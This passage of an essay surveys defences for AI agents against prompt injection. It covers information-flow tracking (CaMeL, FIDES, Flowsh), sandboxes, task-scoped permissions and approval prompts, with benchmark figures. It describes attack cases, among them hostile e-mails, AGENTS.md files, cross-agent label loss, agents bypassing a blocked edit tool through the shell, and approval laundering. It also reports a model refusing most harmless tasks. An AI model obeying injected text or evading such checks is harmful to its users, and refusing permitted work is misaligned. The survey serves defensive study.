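The most systematic comparison is *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It lists 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and checks whether AI agents have an equivalent of each. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 had none, and most of those 65 were protections. According to the researchers, this is because operating systems treat a running program as possibly hostile, whereas agents treat the model as a cooperative part of the software. The count weights minor and vital mechanisms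 equally, so it does not measure how much less safe agents are.

Each of the old protections relied on particular properties of macros, scripts or discs. Agents share only some of those properties, so a general resemblance isn't enough to show which protections would work again.

### Blocking by type

Office could recognise macros without running them, and Outlook could do the same with scripts. The same approach works for some of what an agent reads. For example, a developer can stop a coding agent from loading settings files in folders the user hasn't approved, or from treating an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder as guidance.

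It does not work for ordinary text, because an instruction to an agent looks like any other sentence. "Please send the March figures to this address" could be a colleague's request, a quotation or an attack.

*AI Injection Attacks* (2025), by Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, considers restricting which websites agents can visit instead. Microsoft's SmartScreen service already warns people about sites that spread malware or steal passwords, and Lawrence thinks it should protect agents too. But SmartScreen would probably not recognise a page that contained a prompt injection. Allowing only reputable sites would not be enough either, because many of them carry comments, advertisements and text from elsewhere. An agent reading a well-known shop's website, for example, also reads product reviews written by strangers.

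### Tracking where text came from

The Mark of the Web let Office treat a stranger's document differently from the user's own. An agent needs a label that persists when the agent summarises what it reads, combines it with other material and acts on the result. Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, provides such labels by attaching them to data and passing them on to everything derived from it.

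Two systems, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, applied the technique to agents in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) attributes CaMeL to Google DeepMind, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES in detail. Both systems build on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between a planning model, which can use tools but normally does not see untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but cannot use tools.

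Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her latest three e-mails and send the summary to Maria, her manager. One e-mail is from a stranger and asks for the file accounts.xlsx. An agent built like FIDES would do the following:

1. The planning model reads the user's request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the three e-mails.
2. The program fetches them, labels them untrusted and stores them under a name such as emails_1. The planning model sees only that name.
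3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise emails_1. The quarantined model reads the stranger's request, but it cannot open or send a file. The program stores the summary under another name, also labelled untrusted.
4. The planning model asks to send the summary to Maria. The program allows it because the decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from the user.

The stranger can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it empty, but the request for the file never reaches a model that could send it.

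The design works less well when the user wants the agent to act on an e-mail. Suppose a colleague, Ben, e-mails to ask for accounts.xlsx, and the user tells the agent to deal with his message. The agent has to learn what Ben wants before it can choose its next step. But in CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan as a short program before it has any results, so the agent can handle only the kinds of request the plan covers.

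FIDES is more flexible. Its planning model can send the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the e-mail requests a file. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so the program can pass it to the planning model. This form of blocking by type does work for agents. The planning model can also read Ben's e-mail directly, but the program then treats its later decisions as influenced by untrusted text and restricts what it can do.

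A second label, listing who may read each piece of data, loosens these restrictions. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read text based on both. The program can then let the agent send accounts.xlsx to Ben if he is on the file's list, even after the agent has read his e-mail. The stranger is not on the list, so the program blocks the same request from him or asks the user.

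To label an e-mail, Costa and colleagues infer its permitted readers from its sender and recipients. A spreadsheet on a home computer usually has no list of permitted readers, and few people would want to write one for every file.

### What tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the chat program Slack. Against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. But counting the four groups of tasks equally, FIDES completed only about 50% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without checks. Adding only the checks to the ordinary agent lowered its figure to 42%.

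Many of the tasks failed because the protection worked as intended. Several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want it to do. Better engineering will not remove these failures, because the protection is meant to block that behavior.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, objects to this kind of comparison. Real agents stop to ask for approval before many important actions, but in the tests the unprotected agent carries on as if someone had approved everything. Tracking looks better if the comparison counts needed approvals against an agent. On the same tasks, a basic version of tracking cut the number of approvals an agent needed by up to a third, without reducing the number of tasks it completed.

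CaMeL also seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Stronger models were better at planning ahead for what they might find.

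Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that untrusted text can lose its label when it passes between agents. In their example, one agent reads a database, another coordinates the work and a third sends messages. CaMeL protects each of them separately. The coordinating agent includes a summary of the database in its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database becomes trusted. Files inside disc images once escaped the Mark of the Web in a similar way. The researchers fixed the problem by sending the untrusted text separately from the request. This stopped every attack in their tests and lowered the task completion rate by about another three percentage points.

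### Labels that stay on files

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends tracking to the commands that coding agents type. Nobody can reliably predict what a command will do, so this Microsoft system monitors which files and websites the command reads while it runs. It holds back any changes to files until it has checked the labels, and blocks forbidden network requests before they leave the computer. It also stores a label with each file, so text that an agent saves from a web page is still marked as untrusted days later.

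Missing labels are less of a weakness in Flowsh than in Office because Flowsh users can choose a default for unlabelled files. In the paper's example, the default is untrusted and private.

With nobody available to approve requests, Flowsh completed all 24 test runs of office tasks that did not mix untrusted text with private data, but only 6 of the 27 runs that did. The work people want from a personal agent typically mixes the two. Answering mail, for instance, involves a stranger's message and the user's own calendar.

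### Scanning for hostile text

AMSI lets an antivirus program check a PowerShell script just before it runs, and Claude Code's reviewing software checks the agent's actions at a similar point. But the reviewer often has to judge whether the user would have wanted the action, and an AI model can get that wrong.

Filtering incoming text is harder, because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. Researchers have often tested such defences only against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence, as a determined criminal would. They got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Antivirus makers faced the same problem, since virus writers could test a new virus against antivirus products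 before releasing it.

Models can also resist prompt injection without a filter. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this by running 949 combinations of task and attack on each model without CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76% |
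| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78% |

The newest models in the table did far better than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. But a low figure does not always mean that a model detected the attack. Flash Lite completed only 28% of harmless tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it detected a well-known security test. If it refused that often in ordinary use, people would soon look for a way to turn the refusals off.

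These figures come from a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Even GPT-5.5's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, which would give a 33% chance over 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that recognises one version of an attack may refuse every similar one, while an attacker who learns from each failure will improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero as immunity, because adaptive attackers in larger tests have succeeded against every leading model tested.

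The number of possible victims also matters. The criminals behind Emotet emailed malicious macros on a huge scale and needed only a few people to click. A prompt injection that worked on one agent in a hundred could still be profitable if sending it cost almost nothing.

### Confining the agent

Confinement limits what an agent can do after an attack has succeeded. Microsoft's agent workspace in Windows does this with a separate account. In October 2026 Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whatever their origin, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*. A couple of weeks earlier, Microsoft had introduced new infrastructure for containing agents in Windows.

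An agent needs many more permissions than Adobe's PDF reader, so it is harder to confine. Lawrence's example is an agent asked to book a table, order flowers and e-mail a reminder to the user's wife. Denying the agent access to the user's accounts would prevent most of the harm it could do, but would also stop it from doing any of these tasks.

Kim and colleagues measured the trade-off with GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything the model does once it has read the hostile text. The table shows results with nobody available to approve requests:

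| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Programming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94% | 78% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76% | 65% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47% | 2% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 59% | 62% |

The standard sandbox combined settings from Claude Code's cloud and desktop versions. It protected important configuration files and allowed connections only to commonly used sites. It stopped most attacks with moderate drawbacks, and agents completed more office tasks in it than with Flowsh. The strict sandbox was safe but nearly useless for programming.

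Ordinary sandboxes look much weaker in Commey's *Names Are Not Objects* (2026). Of 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against a list of approved tools, and 56 still succeeded when an ordinary sandbox was used alongside the list. Kim and colleagues placed hostile text in everyday tasks and checked whether the sandbox contained the result, whereas Commey collected attacks meant to find gaps in such protections, including ten that researchers had already disclosed against real products. Neither set represents the attacks criminals use most often, so neither success rate predicts how many people would suffer an attack.

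Commey traces many of the failures to rules that approve a name, such as a file name, when the name can point to something else. This is close to the problem Hardy described at Tymshare, and Commey's design resembles Hardy's remedy. The agent must send each request to a separate program, a broker like the one in Adobe Reader, which finds the actual file or program the name refers to before deciding whether to allow the request.

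Only 2 of the 74 attacks succeeded against Commey's prototype, which held another 14 for a person to review. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer tasks, because a single blocked step can stop a task. Commey wrote both the defence and the attacks, so an outsider might find more gaps.

### Permissions that depend on the task

A phone app does much the same thing every day, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent's needs change with every request. If the user asks it to comment on issue 7745 in a software project, it only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it no longer needs to write. Software could work out these permissions from each request, but requests are often vague, and the earlier conversation may contain a stranger's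 text.

Agents that operate the screen need different rules because a click reveals little by itself. One option is to check the browser's requests to websites, where posting a comment looks different from reading one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) takes another approach, adapting CaMeL to these agents. The planning model generates the whole plan before it receives any screen content, and a quarantined model then describes what the screenshots show.

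A rule also has to cover every route to the same result. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that an agent could run a command to make a change that its file-editing tool had blocked. The makers had applied the check to that one tool instead of to everything the agent did. The AutoRun setting that left some routes open until 2009 had the same kind of fault.

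Operating systems are less help when an agent damages its own memory or instruction files, because the agent often has good reasons to change them. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of protecting these files on Linux. File permissions either left the attacker another way to make the change or also blocked the agent's legitimate updates. Protected backups repaired every kind of damage tested, but someone still has to know which backup predates the attack, and restoring it may lose useful notes written since. For ordinary users, a dated history of changes to these files would probably be more useful than stricter permissions.

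### Permission prompts and tired users

Microsoft, Apple and Oracle all put prompts in front of risky features, and people learned to click through many of them. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Bonnie Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) documents this habituation with brain scans. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

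People heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's encryption, which were often false alarms. A prompt can therefore work if it is rare and usually right.

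Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests are harmless, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. The risk depends on how many harmful requests people approve, which the overall approval rate doesn't show. The decline in attention is more worrying because it suggests that people are more likely to approve a harmful request when it comes after many others.

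Asking for approval less often should help keep users from tiring of the requests. In tests with a simulated user available to approve requests, Flowsh asked 1.2 times per completed office task, while an agent that sought approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe asked 6.7 times. For programming tasks, the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. Flowsh completed somewhat fewer tasks (88% versus 96% for office work). In 39 of 45 attacks, its first request for approval concerned the attack, so the user would not yet have grown tired of clicking. However, the simulated user always gave the right answer, and nobody has shown that real people would refuse the harmful request.

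### Approving more than the prompt describes

Even an attentive user can judge only what the prompt shows. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 111 records of approved actions with what happened afterwards. In 40 cases, the record left out at least one kind of effect, such as changing a file or connecting to the internet. In one example, Claude Code asked to install the packages a project needed. The prompt showed the exact command, but the installation also ran a script belonging to the project, which wrote more files.

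That script was harmless, and the same thing would have happened if a person had typed the command. But an attacker who can change a project's scripts could make an approved command do something else without changing the words the user sees in the prompt. Apple's prompt for AppleScript has a similar limit.

General knowledge about what each command does reduced the 40 incomplete records to 17, and information from the project's own files reduced them to 13. Zhang and colleagues then built a system that predicts a command's effects before asking for approval. In a separate test on 17 pieces of work, it cut the number of missing effects from 10 to 3. However, it asked for a further approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in 9 of those the command did nothing unexpected. Giving users more complete information this way therefore brings back the fatigue that reducing the number of prompts was meant to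 prevent. A more selective rule asked in only 7 cases, but it missed 2 of the 7 in which the original record was incomplete.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest having the user vouch for a text once, before the agent reads it, instead of approving each action. For an e-mail that lists ten jobs, the agent would make one request instead of ten. This suits a list from a colleague, which the user can read first. It is riskier for a long document, because a user who glances at the first page may vouch for hidden text on the ninth.

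Christodorescu and colleagues explain that traditional security engineering favours checking every request afresh because circumstances may have changed since the last approval. Software can do this millions of times, but a person would get bored. Approval prompts are probably most useful for the few decisions that only the user can make, such as whether a stranger should receive a particular file.

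### What agents have that macros lacked

Agents may well be easier to protect than this comparison suggests because, unlike Word, they can refuse a harmful instruction. The newest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested resisted nearly all of a standard set of attacks, and stronger models also lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. If both trends continue, strict protection could reduce performance so little that it becomes practical to turn on by default.

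The Windows 95 essay also grants that, after decades of viruses and spam, developers are much better at detecting attacks and responding quickly than they were in 1995. It quotes a Google security manager, Wen, who called real prompt injections "exceedingly rare" in 2025 and hoped that several layers of defence would eventually spare ordinary users from worrying about them. The layers do not all have to be perfect, because an attack that gets past the model may still fail at the sandbox, provided the two do not share a weakness.

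But attackers can also use AI models to produce new versions of a prompt as fast as developers block the old ones. Lawrence thinks commercial pressure discourages caution, because each company fears losing customers to a rival with a more powerful and less restricted agent. A company may then respond to a better model by removing a restriction, which would cancel some of the gain.

A fast fix helps most when the vendor controls the software, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. An AI company can likewise replace a model or add a filter for all its users within hours. But an agent on a personal computer also depends on files and settings that the company does not control. If the agent has already changed those settings by following a hostile AGENTS.md file, switching to a better model will not restore them.
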